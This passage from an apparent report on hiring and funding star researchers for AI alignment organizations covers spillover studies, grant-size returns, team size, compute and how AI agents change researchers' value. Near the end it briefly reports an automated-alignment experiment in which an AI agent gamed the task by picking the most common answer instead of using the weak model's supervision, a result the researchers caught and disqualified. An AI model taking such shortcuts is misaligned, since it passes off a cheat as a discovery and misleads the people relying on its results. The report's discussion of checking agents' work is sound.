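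Much of the new work was important. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers, and the number of little-cited papers fell slightly. Most of the researchers behind the increase had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They addressed its central questions, but drew on more recent ideas from other areas and mostly did not cite the star. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers overturned existing knowledge, and describe the change as many small improvements.

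Stars do not seem to have used formal power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that assess grant applications, and another three were journal editors. Nearly all the increase came in subfields that had lost an especially distinguished star, so outsiders may have thought it unwise to compete with someone so eminent. There was also weaker evidence that outsiders were less likely to enter if the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled much of the funding.

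These results don't show that science would be better off without stars. The newcomers did not publish more in total but moved their effort from other subjects, which presumably lost something, though nobody knows how much. The stars had also built up the subfields that newcomers later found worth entering. The biggest increases came where the star's own work had been losing momentum in the years before death, and the deaths of older stars had little effect. Azoulay and colleagues add that a leader who can control entry may be useful when a field is very young, because shared methods let people build on one another's results.

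The collaborators in *Superstar Extinction* did produce less after losing a star, but other people partly or wholly made up for the lost work. The spillover of two to four average coauthors therefore measures a star's value to their collaborators, and the field lost less than that, at least in papers.

Even a friendly star can become less useful to collaborators. Andersen, Mors and Jeppesen (2025), in *The Downside of Co-Author Success in Scientific Collaborations*, studied 1,553 scientists and 4,433 papers, and found that a scientist's performance tended to fall when their coauthors became more prominent, probably because prominent people join more projects and have less time for each. The decline was smaller when the two worked in similar areas. This is a correlation, so something other than the coauthor's prominence might explain the decline.

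### What carries over to small alignment teams

The best evidence comes from biology and medicine, where scientists usually run their own laboratories and collaborate across institutions. A small alignment organization has far fewer people than the 47 coauthors of a typical star, so a star there has fewer colleagues to help. But those colleagues often all work on the same agenda, unlike most members of a university department, so the star may help each of them more.

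If a star on a team of ten raises the productivity of each of the nine colleagues by 5 percent, the spillover is worth just under half an average researcher. If the colleagues all work on topics close to the star's and gain 17 percent, the amount such coauthors lost when a star died, it is worth about one and a half average researchers. Adding the spillover raises the expected value of the candidate who looks like the best in a hundred from 2.8 average researchers to between 3.3 and 4.3. The candidate is then a better buy than average researchers at three times their salary, but still not at ten times. These estimates are on the high side, because the studies measured people who had already become stars, and many candidates who look outstanding never do.

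Spillovers may be larger for junior staff, whom the studies of deaths mostly leave out. The harm to German doctoral students and the larger differences among junior coauthors in the 2026 study both suggest that inexperienced people rely more on those around them. But a star can closely mentor only a few juniors, which limits how much the team gains, and some stars will prefer to work alone. An organization that pays extra for spillovers should agree with the star beforehand on how much time they will spend on other people's projects.

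A researcher who produces three times the average and gives a day a week to colleagues gives up about 0.6 of an average researcher's output. On a team with nine colleagues, the help is worthwhile if it raises their output by more than about 7 percent. In an organization where people work on unrelated topics, a maven who likes reading drafts may be a better choice for this role, since the maven would give up less research to do it.

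Stars benefit their employers most by attracting better recruits, but an employer needs open posts to hire them. Agrawal and colleagues advise departments to hire a star when several existing staff work in related areas and the department can hire more people soon afterwards. An alignment organization that spends its entire budget on one star loses much of the benefit, because it has no colleagues for the star to help and no jobs for the people the star attracts. Little-known organizations probably have the most to gain from hiring a star, as departments outside the top 25 did.

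Employers should also plan for the star to leave, because alignment researchers change jobs much more often than they die in mid-career. In the biology departments, a star's departure was associated with a fall of about 21 percent in the remaining colleagues' output, and later recruits had records about 45 percent weaker. A team can reduce the damage by making sure at least two people understand each important project. It can also keep working with a star who has moved to another organization.

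Nobody has tested whether eminent alignment researchers discourage outsiders, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organize collaboration differently. But the conditions they describe could easily arise in alignment, a field of about 1,100 people. A well-known researcher's former students and colleagues may advise the funders, supervise the fellows and review the papers on a topic. In that case, a funder could set aside some money for people who want to work on the same problem with different methods, and ask someone outside the researcher's circle to assess the applications.

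## Whether more resources for one researcher keep paying off

An organization that has hired an outstanding researcher must still decide how much money, staff and computing power to give them. Even if that researcher is the best person to receive a first million dollars, someone else may be a better choice for the fifth million.

### The first million and the fifth

The average return on a budget is total output divided by total spending, while the marginal return is the output added by the next dollar. Suppose output grows with the square root of funding, an ordinary researcher produces 1 unit with $1 million, and a star produces three times as much with the same budget.

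| Star's budget | Total output | Average per million | Added by the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $2 million | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.24 |
| $3 million | 5.2 | 1.7 | 0.95 |
| $4 million | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| $5 million | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.71 |

The star's third million adds only 0.95 units, less than the 1 unit an ordinary researcher produces with a first million. Giving the star $2 million and three ordinary researchers $1 million each therefore produces 7.2 units, while giving the star all $5 million produces 6.7, even though the star still averages 1.3 units per million at that level.

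That example assumes that plenty of ordinary researchers are waiting for their first million. If there are few people to fund, the star should get much more. In general, if output equals ability × fundingᵇ, total output is highest when each person's budget is proportional to ability raised to the power 1/(1 − b). When b is 0.5, as in the table, someone three times as able as a colleague should get nine times the money. So very unequal budgets can make sense even with diminishing returns, provided the funder knows who is more able.

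| How a funder splits $10 million between a star and an ordinary researcher | Total output |
|---|---|
| $9 million to the star | 10.0 |
| $5 million each | 8.9 |
| $9 million to the ordinary researcher | 6.0 |

Giving $9 million to one of the two researchers beats an equal split only if the funder picks the star at least 74 percent of the time. In a field with a sigma of 1, a structured interview of average validity would rank the star above a colleague a third as productive about 64 percent of the time. An assessment with a validity of 0.7 would do so about 78 percent of the time.

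### What larger grants go with

Most studies compare researchers who received different amounts of resources. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) followed 374 Canadian university scientists who won grants from the country's main science council in 2002. They counted the papers these scientists published from 2003 to 2006 and the citations those papers had received by 2012, then estimated b for each field. The table converts their estimates into the extra output associated with a doubled grant.

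| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +32% | +79% | +31% |
| Citations | +69% | +120% | +66% |
| Citations to the best paper | +48% | +73% | +49% |
| Number of highly cited papers | +16% | +16% | +35% |

If returns were constant, every figure would be 100 percent. Nearly all are lower, but the citation estimates are too imprecise to rule out constant returns in any of the three fields. Grant size explained at most 28 percent of the differences between researchers.

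Fortin and Currie then compared one researcher on twice the average grant with two researchers on average grants. The single researcher's most cited paper typically had 14 percent fewer citations than the pair's. The pair also wrote 20 percent more papers that were highly cited. Much of this advantage comes from having two chances at a highly cited paper, which is the many-bets argument for hiring widely.

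If a council gives its largest grants to its best scientists, large grants will go with more output even if the money does nothing, so output may rise less with funding than the table suggests. The bias could run the other way if the council gives more to people whose experiments are expensive, though Fortin and Currie think this mattered little in their data. They also found that scientists whose grants grew in the following four years did not, on average, publish more. That is better evidence about the effect of money, because it compares each scientist with their own earlier record.

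The grants were modest, however, and paid for supplies, fieldwork and students. The universities paid the professors, who would have done some research without a grant. An alignment non-profit's budget has to cover the researcher's salary, so the first dollars it spends on a researcher matter far more than the first grant dollars did in Canada.

Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, measured novelty instead of citations. They studied 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, and searched the lead researchers' papers for "emerging keywords", the indexing terms whose use was growing fastest in a given year. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these keywords, but not in proportion to the money. Grants of less than 5 million yen (about $45,000 at typical exchange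 rates of the time) produced the most per yen. For keywords that later became very common, average output stopped rising at grants of about 50 million yen and was lower above that.

This design favors small grants. Ohniwa and colleagues credited each grant with everything its lead researcher published from the same institution in the next six years. A scientist with a university salary and two other grants might publish ten papers after winning a tiny grant, and all ten would count as its results. They left out papers by other project members because they thought counting them could bias the comparison, especially for larger grants, which tend to involve more researchers. But those papers are part of what a large grant pays for, so leaving them out makes large grants look less productive. The study also cannot show what the same researchers would have done without the money.

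### What the evidence says together

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers. Nineteen of them examined how results varied with grant size, and 17 of those found a negative relationship, no relationship, or returns that flattened or diminished above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants went with better results, but did not look for a point where returns began to fall.

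A count like this combines very different findings. If returns diminish, another dollar for a star researcher still adds some output, but if funding and output are unrelated, it adds none. The thresholds also vary. Among 2,938 grants from one branch of the NIH, output per laboratory declined above about $750,000, while a study of another branch found diminishing returns only above about $4.5 million. These figures are closer than they look, because the first is for a laboratory's funding in a year and the second is for a whole grant, which usually lasts several years.

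Twenty-two of the 24 empirical studies in the review used observational data, and ten relied on simple correlations. One of the more careful studies compared holders of well-funded South African research chairs with similar scientists who had no chair. Each additional paper from the chairs cost 22 times as much. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that most countries have concentrated funding too much. Their evidence comes mainly from North American biomedicine.

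*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates how productive each professor believed they would be, rather than counting papers. It uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. A professor who would give up $5,000 for an extra $20,000 of funding presumably expects to do more with it than one who would give up $1,000. The estimates adjust for differences in how much people value income and free time.

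Within broad fields, the researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th, or 29 times in narrower comparisons. If productivity is log-normal, these ratios imply a sigma between 1.3 and 1.5, well above the 1 that fits counts of published papers. More productive researchers already tended to have more money and time, but Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that the best division of existing resources would raise total output by about 160 percent.

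Bertolotti and colleagues' method separates the value of money from the choice of recipient better than the grant studies do, because it estimates what more resources would be worth to each person. But it relies on hypothetical choices, and overconfident researchers can look productive. Bertolotti and colleagues call their figures plausible upper bounds. To get close to a 160 percent gain, a funder would also have to identify the people who could use the money best.

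### The NIH's proposed cap

In June 2026, the NIH proposed limiting each lead researcher to two, three or four of its research grants at a time, citing diminishing returns. Its *Request for Information* (2026) estimated that a cap of two would free $3.53 billion for about 5,230 more grants, and that a cap of four would free $1.28 billion. In 2025, 10.7 percent of NIH lead researchers had three or more grants.

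According to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), 40 percent of nearly 3,300 responses opposed the cap, 27 percent supported it and 32 percent had mixed views. Opponents doubted that the number of grants measures the scale of a laboratory's research. About 750 responses suggested capping dollars instead. NIH had not announced a decision when it published the responses in August.

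The NIH had tried a similar limit on grants per researcher in 2017 and dropped it within weeks. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* recalls a Harvard scientist's objection that a sports team wants the quarterback Tom Brady on the field for every play. Brady's average performance justifies playing him every time because he plays one game at a time, but a researcher with a fourth grant has to divide their attention among all four.

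Good Science Project also objects that the studies behind the cap show only correlation. It suggests that the NIH test the idea by randomly assigning proposals to two tracks, one of which favors new investigators and people with only one grant, and comparing the results years later. An alignment funder could run a small version of this test by choosing at random which of its borderline requests for extra money to approve.

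### Long-term money for selected people

The best evidence for backing selected people concerns the terms of the funding as well as the amount. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied biologists chosen by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that gives long-term, flexible support and tolerates early failure. NIH grants, by contrast, had shorter review cycles, deliverables agreed in advance and little tolerance at renewal for early failure.

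The study compared the charity's investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists who, Slate reports, had won other prestigious early-career awards, such as Pew and Searle scholarships. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the charity's, and compared how each group's output changed over time. The charity's investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into more novel lines of research.

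This design compares people with similar records, so it deals with selection better than most grant studies do, but the charity's committee may still have seen promise that the records did not show. The investigators also received prestige, freedom and security as well as money, so an employer cannot conclude that doubling a researcher's budget would have the same effect. A three-year commitment with few reporting requirements might provide much of the benefit at little extra cost.

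How money is divided can matter even when the total stays the same. According to *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, researchers at one leading American institution who had more separate grants wrote more papers than others with the same total funding, but the papers were of lower average quality. An organization that wants one important result has some reason to give a researcher one large budget rather than several small ones tied to different projects.

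Expensive equipment is another reason to concentrate money. Suppose an experiment needs $500,000 of equipment to produce anything, and output then grows with the square root of any further spending in millions. A funder with $5 million gets nothing from ten grants of $500,000, 3.5 units of output from five grants of $1 million, and 2.1 units from one grant of $5 million. With this curve, the best grant size is always twice the fixed cost. A fixed cost makes very small grants useless, but returns can still diminish once a researcher has bought the equipment.

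### Large teams and small ones

Much of a large budget goes to people. A group led by Adam Eyre-Walker of the University of Sussex studied nearly 400 heads of biology laboratories in Britain. Times Higher Education reports that laboratories with more people tended to produce more papers over five years (a correlation of 0.43), but that returns diminished as laboratories grew. Several studies reviewed by Aagaard and colleagues favor groups of about five to eight people.

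Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, argued that team size also changes the kind of work people do. They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored a work as disruptive if later work cited it without citing the earlier work it drew on, and as developing if later work cited both. Smaller teams tended to produce more disruptive work. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it can't be explained simply by original people preferring small teams.

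The score is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, minus the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, divided by the number that cite the paper or any of its references. Suppose 30 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite it together with one of its references, and 50 cite only the references. The score is 10/100, or 0.10. If the paper had listed more references, ten of the first 30 might also have cited one of them, and another 50 papers might have cited only the references. The score would then be −10/150, or about −0.07, although the paper's ideas would be the same.

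*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) showed that longer reference lists do lower scores in this way. In its reanalysis, the link between larger teams and lower scores was very small, and it reversed for teams of eight or more. The finding by Wu and colleagues therefore only weakly supports keeping alignment teams small. *Researcher dynamics in the generation of Emerging Topics* (2022) adds some independent support. It reports that smaller groups with fewer previous contributions to a topic tended to start the life science topics that were in the class of Nobel Prize-winning work.

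The Good Science Project points out that even if small teams have more original ideas, science needs large teams to make use of them. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, but Howard Florey and others spent years on trials and on learning to manufacture it. In alignment, one or two people might think of a new way to detect deception, but making it reliable enough for an AI company to use every day could take a dozen engineers.

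Large teams can also harm junior members' careers. *The NIH is proposing a grant cap that could help some labs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study which found that as teams grew, junior scientists became less likely to win funding or tenure and more likely to leave academia. Good Science Project blames universities for rewarding mainly lead authors. An alignment organization that builds a large team around a star researcher could avoid some of this harm by letting junior researchers lead parts of the work under their own names.

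### Computing power, engineers and model access

An experiment that works only above a certain size has a fixed computing cost. A researcher studying how a small model represents a concept may need one rented machine. Someone testing whether a training method still works on a very large model may need enough money for dozens of such projects, and with only half that amount might get no useful result.

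MATS offers each fellow up to $16,000 a month for computing, or about $44,000 over 12 weeks. If all 120 fellows in a cohort spent the full amount, the total would be about $5.3 million. Dividing the money equally suits fellows, who mostly need to show what they can do on small projects. An organization with the same sum and one promising large experiment might do better to pool the money for that experiment.

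AI companies have far more computing power, but their safety teams compete for it with product teams. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received close to that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. A star researcher who joins a company for its computing power should therefore ask for a written commitment to a specific allocation.

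More computing power eventually stops helping a researcher who has no time to use it. Suppose a researcher can design and interpret ten experiments a week, at $1,000 each. Raising their weekly budget from $4,000 to $10,000 lets them run six more, though probably less promising ones, since a sensible researcher runs the best first. Above $10,000, extra money adds nothing unless someone else can design experiments or interpret the results. Similarly, in the model by Bertolotti and colleagues, doubling both money and research time doubles output, but doubling only the money less than doubles it. Relieving a star of administration may therefore be worth more than a larger budget. The median professor in their survey would give up $68 of salary to avoid an hour of administrative work, but only 10 cents for a dollar of research funding, so avoiding that hour was worth about as much as $680 in funding.

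Engineering support is often more valuable when researchers share it. Suppose an engineer can build a tool that makes its users 5 percent more productive. If the only user is a star who produces three times the average, the gain is 0.15 of an average researcher's output. If 20 average researchers use it, the gain is one average researcher's output. A star should have a dedicated engineer only if the work is too specialized for others to use, or if the engineer would make the star at least a third more productive, enough to match the gain from the shared tool.

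Access to an AI company's unreleased models is harder to share. Every additional person with access adds some risk of a leak, and company staff have to vet outsiders, set up secure systems and answer questions. Most of that effort comes before the first experiment, so a company may reasonably give a few outside researchers deep access for a year instead of 50 people a few weeks each. Much research on the inner workings of models can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the few places should go to researchers whose questions require the newest models, even if they are not the best known.

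Computing power is also easier to take back than a job or a salary. An organization can give one researcher most of its machines for a month, look at the results and then reassign the machines. A wrong guess wastes a month of computing, so the organization can act on much weaker evidence than it would need for a very expensive hire.

An organization can also measure marginal returns among its own staff with a version of the survey by Bertolotti and colleagues. It could give each researcher a budget to divide between computing power, engineering time and research assistants, and see what they buy. Someone who keeps choosing an assistant over more computing power probably has enough computing power already. Before increasing a star researcher's budget, the organization should ask how they would spend the extra money and compare the answer with the best request it recently turned down.

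## How AI changes the value of human researchers

Much of a star researcher's budget pays people to write code and run experiments, and AI agents now do a growing part of that work. This could narrow the differences in productivity between researchers by giving everyone agents that can competently code, debug and run experiments. It could also widen them, because output would then depend on research taste and on how many agents one person can direct well.

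AI systems already do some of the work of planning research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that the best model they tested designed experiments for assigned machine-learning problems more efficiently than human experts did. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) note that AI is quickly solving open problems in mathematics. They also found that 2026 models designed better studies of American politics than a leading scholar had published, though the models mostly chose less valuable questions.

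### Taste times execution

Suppose a researcher's output is taste multiplied by execution. Four researchers score 1 or 3 on each, and any of them can hand the execution to an AI agent. In the last column of the table, researchers who score 3 on taste can direct three agents at once without losing quality, while the others can direct only one.

| Taste | Execution | No AI | Agent with execution of 2 | Agent with execution of 6 | Agent with execution of 6, strong taste directs three |
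|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Best compared with worst | | 9 times | 4.5 times | 3 times | 9 times |

Inequality falls as the agent improves, then rises again once people differ in how many agents they can direct. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) found the same pattern in many of the cases it modeled. The result depends on how people's skills are correlated. If a team had only the two middle researchers, one with good ideas who codes badly and one with the reverse, they would start equal at 3 units each, and the strong agent would make one of them three times as productive as the other.

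Ratios can also mislead an employer. With the strong agent, the best researcher produces only three times as much as the worst, but the gap between them has grown from 8 units to 12. If a unit of research is worth as much as before, taste is worth a larger premium in dollars, even though the ratio has shrunk.

Suppose taste and execution contribute equally and independently to a sigma of 1. If AI makes everyone equally good at execution, sigma falls to 0.7 and the top tenth's share of output falls from 39 to 28 percent. If people also vary in how many agents they can direct, by as much as they vary in taste, and the two have a correlation of 0.5, sigma rises to 1.2 and the top tenth's share to 48 percent.

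If AI made all researchers equally good at execution, the best would be harder to identify, because coding tests and work samples probably measure execution better than taste. Suppose an employer's assessment has a correlation of 0.6 with execution and 0.1 with taste. While both matter equally, the assessment's correlation with log output is about 0.5, the figure in the earlier hiring examples, and a candidate who looks like the best in a hundred should produce about three times as much as one who looks average. Once AI equalizes execution, the correlation falls to 0.1, and the stronger-looking candidate should produce only about 18 percent more. The employer would need a different assessment to justify paying much more for that candidate.

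### Novices and experts using AI

Most early trials found that AI narrowed productivity differences between workers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of them. An AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15 percent more issues an hour on average, but the gain was 30 to 34 percent for novices and less skilled agents and small for the most experienced. Among 758 consultants, AI improved performance by about 43 percent for the weaker half and 17 percent for the stronger half.

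In an experiment by Cruces and colleagues, 1,174 adults in Argentina had to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With an AI assistant, the gap was 0.14. In a follow-up without AI, the gap among people who had used the assistant was 0.20.

In all these studies, somebody else chose the task. The studies are good evidence about execution, but they don't cover the choice of problem, where taste matters most.

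Among programmers who choose their own work, by contrast, experienced ones seem to gain more from AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 programmers up to the end of 2024. They then compared American programmers' output at different times. Using AI at the average level of late 2024 was associated with 6.2 percent more code changes from experienced programmers. Early-career programmers showed no significant gain, although newcomers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced. The study did not measure the quality of the changes, and some programmers may have adopted AI because they were already getting busier.

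According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), AI narrowed differences between users where it passed on expertise that weaker users lacked or did a task reliably well, but widened them where users had to decide which output to accept. For example, when Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended business advice from AI, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost. Similarly, in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained, but skill at eliciting, filtering and checking the model's answers did. A researcher working on an open problem is in much the same position as the entrepreneurs, because nobody already knows the right answer.

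The best-known trial of AI tools with experienced developers is now out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The early-2025 tools made them 19 percent slower, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

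In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had been in the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the other 47 took 4 percent less. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. But some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR therefore thinks the true gains are probably larger. The developers who refused may include those who gained most, in which case the trial also understates how much developers now differ.

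The newest evidence on scientists is a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reported in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The 637 American and British researchers surveyed estimated that AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours would raise output by about a fifth if researchers used the saved time as productively as the rest. The backlog suggests they often can't, because ideas now arrive faster than anyone can test them. This makes researchers who can tell which hypotheses deserve a test more valuable. The survey data are self-reported, and Google sells AI.

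Work at AI companies suggests that one person can now direct a large amount of work done by AI. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By the models' estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers use such tools far more effectively than juniors, who often accept badly designed code that somebody later has to rewrite. This fits the view that AI widens differences in productivity, although the interviewees were giving their impressions.

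### What alignment employers expect

Employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They expected to need more people who start new research agendas and more people with the taste and strategic judgement to direct AI systems.

These forecasts come from team leads, founders and hiring managers, and people in those jobs tend to believe they have the skills that are predicted to gain value. The interviews also took place just before AI got much better at designing research. Jaffe and Sherburn date the start of that acceleration to December 2025, and in Hall and Myers's comparison, models began to beat the published designs consistently in 2026. Employers who expected AI to take over execution and leave taste to people had seen much less evidence about AI's taste than exists now.

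A hiring forecast can also cause what it predicts, because an organization that expects to need fewer junior researchers will open fewer junior posts, whether or not AI turns out to be able to do the work.

### Whether AI will supply taste as well

Jaffe and Sherburn measured research taste separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI coder ran the experiments on a single graphics processor. The 24 human experts worked with the same coder, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. For example, if the best human attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's multiplier would be 2.

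Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for a human. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, however much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and has not accelerated.

None of the 540 model submissions checked contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones, so this is not evidence that people will keep an advantage in originality. A stronger reason to doubt that the models' results would carry over to other research is that each task came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure. The models also did not choose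 which problems to work on.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could reach. After five more days and about $18,000, the copies of Claude had closed 97 percent. But their best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts may make up for a lack of research taste, and that evaluating results could become harder than having ideas.

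Chen and colleagues studied alignment failures that researchers can already measure, comparing AI agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers had addressed, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150, so an employer can afford about 37 hours of an agent's attempts for each hour of a researcher's time.

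In both alignment experiments, people had already decided which problem mattered and how to measure success. Choosing a worthwhile problem may remain a human advantage for longer, but skill at it is hard to verify. Hall and Myers had doctoral students and AI models compare proposals from 19 models with condensed papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without telling them which was which. Graders preferred Snyder's questions overall, but the human graders did not consistently agree with one another. Alignment organizations may have the same difficulty when hiring for research taste, since two senior researchers can disagree about a candidate's agenda and have no score to settle the disagreement.

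### Where future senior researchers will come from

If employers give junior work to agents, fewer people will get the practice they need to become seniors. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Lichtinger reports that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Trials that give juniors and seniors the same task cannot detect this effect, because juniors usually do different tasks from seniors, and AI can often take those tasks over.

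Juniors who do get hired may learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. According to PPC Land, the 52 participants averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards if they had used AI and 67 percent if they had not. Those who used AI finished only slightly faster. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that the AI users did worst on debugging, which matters because checking an agent's work requires much the same skill. But Shen and Tamkin found three ways of using AI that preserved learning, all of which kept the developer thinking about the problem. A mentor could require fellows to predict an experiment's result before an agent runs it, and to explain any surprise before starting another.

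A pause in junior hiring would do most of its damage years later. Suppose the field has 200 senior researchers, 10 percent leave each year, and juniors need three years to replace them. If every employer stopped hiring juniors for two years, the number of seniors would stay at 200 for the first three years, then fall to about 160 over the next two because no juniors would be ready to replace those who left. As with other field-building, no single organization has much reason to pay to prevent this.

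Training more juniors makes sense only if human seniors are still valuable when the training ends. If the chance of that is 50%, the earlier estimate of $310,000 per additional researcher from fellowships doubles to about $620,000 per researcher whose work is still valuable. This may still be a good price if the researcher stays for several years. A funder who is confident that AI will match senior researchers within three years should spend the money on something else.

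### How each strategy should change

If outstanding researchers can direct many AI agents well, an organization has more reason to concentrate on a few of them and less need to surround them with people who run experiments. But it also takes a new risk, that AI will come to match their research taste. If that happens two years into a four-year contract at ten times the usual salary, the organization will have overpaid for half the term. A shorter contract with a large budget for agents would be safer, because the organization can move the budget to someone else.

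When agents cost $4 an hour, it makes less sense to hire ten people to run experiments for one senior researcher and more sense than before to hire ten people with different questions, because each can now pursue a question without a team. Wen and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. Employers could also run better hiring trials by giving each candidate the same agents for a month, then looking at which questions the candidate chose and which results they refused to believe. A month was probably too short to judge taste when candidates had to write all the code themselves, but it may be long enough now.

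Organizations that invest in infrastructure should spend less on routine engineering and more on checking results. In the Anthropic experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weaker one. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result, but they might have mistaken it for a discovery on a less well-defined problem. For now, senior people who would otherwise mentor juniors have to design tests that agents cannot cheat on and read the work that passes them.

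## Comparing hiring plans with numbers

A small model can compare the three hiring strategies using an average researcher's yearly output as the unit. Apart from salaries and trial costs, its inputs are assumptions that an organization should replace with its own.

### From realised output to forecast output

Let Z be a researcher's place on the bell curve of log output, in standard deviations from the middle. Output is then

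output = exp(σZ − σ²/2),

where subtracting σ²/2 makes the average equal to 1. The employer cannot see Z. It sees a score S, also on a bell curve, which has a correlation of ρ (rho) with Z:

Z = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × E.

Here E is everything the score misses. Forecast output is the average output of everyone with the same score, so the employer has to average over E. Because E has a skewed effect on output, this multiplies the result by exp(σ²(1 − ρ²)/2), which leaves

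forecast output = exp(ρσS − ρ²σ²/2).

This is the first equation with ρσ in place of σ, so forecast output is also log-normal, but with a smaller spread. 80,000 Hours warned that the tail gets thinner the more uncertain an employer is, and the formula shows by how much.

The earlier top-share formula also works for forecasts if we replace σ with ρσ. If σ is 1 and the correlation ρ is 0.4, about what the best single hiring methods achieve, the top 1 percent by forecast should produce Φ(0.4 − 2.326), or 2.7 percent, of all output. Their output per person would be 2.7 times the average.

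| Correlation of score with log output | Top 1% by forecast | Top 10% by forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

These are averages for everyone above the cutoff. A candidate exactly at the 99th percentile, like those in the earlier examples, should produce a little less.

These figures depend only on the product of σ, which measures how unequal researchers are, and ρ, which measures how well employers can spot the best. For hiring purposes, disagreements about either one matter only if they change that product. For example, a σ of 1.5 with a ρ of 0.4 gives the same forecasts as a σ of 1 with a ρ of 0.6.

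80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a normal distribution, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrank as more people applied. When it followed a strongly skewed log-normal, the gap grew, so the top applicant became harder to replace. At a sigma of 0.4, the forecast spread in the example above, the gap stayed about the same. With that spread, the top-ranked applicant should beat the runner-up by about 0.4 of a median researcher's output, whether 10 or 100 people apply.

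The simulation also explains why some employers find it hard to choose. When an organization hired ten people from one large pool, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only about a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. An employer filling several posts should therefore spend little time ranking candidates near the cutoff.

### What the forecast justifies paying

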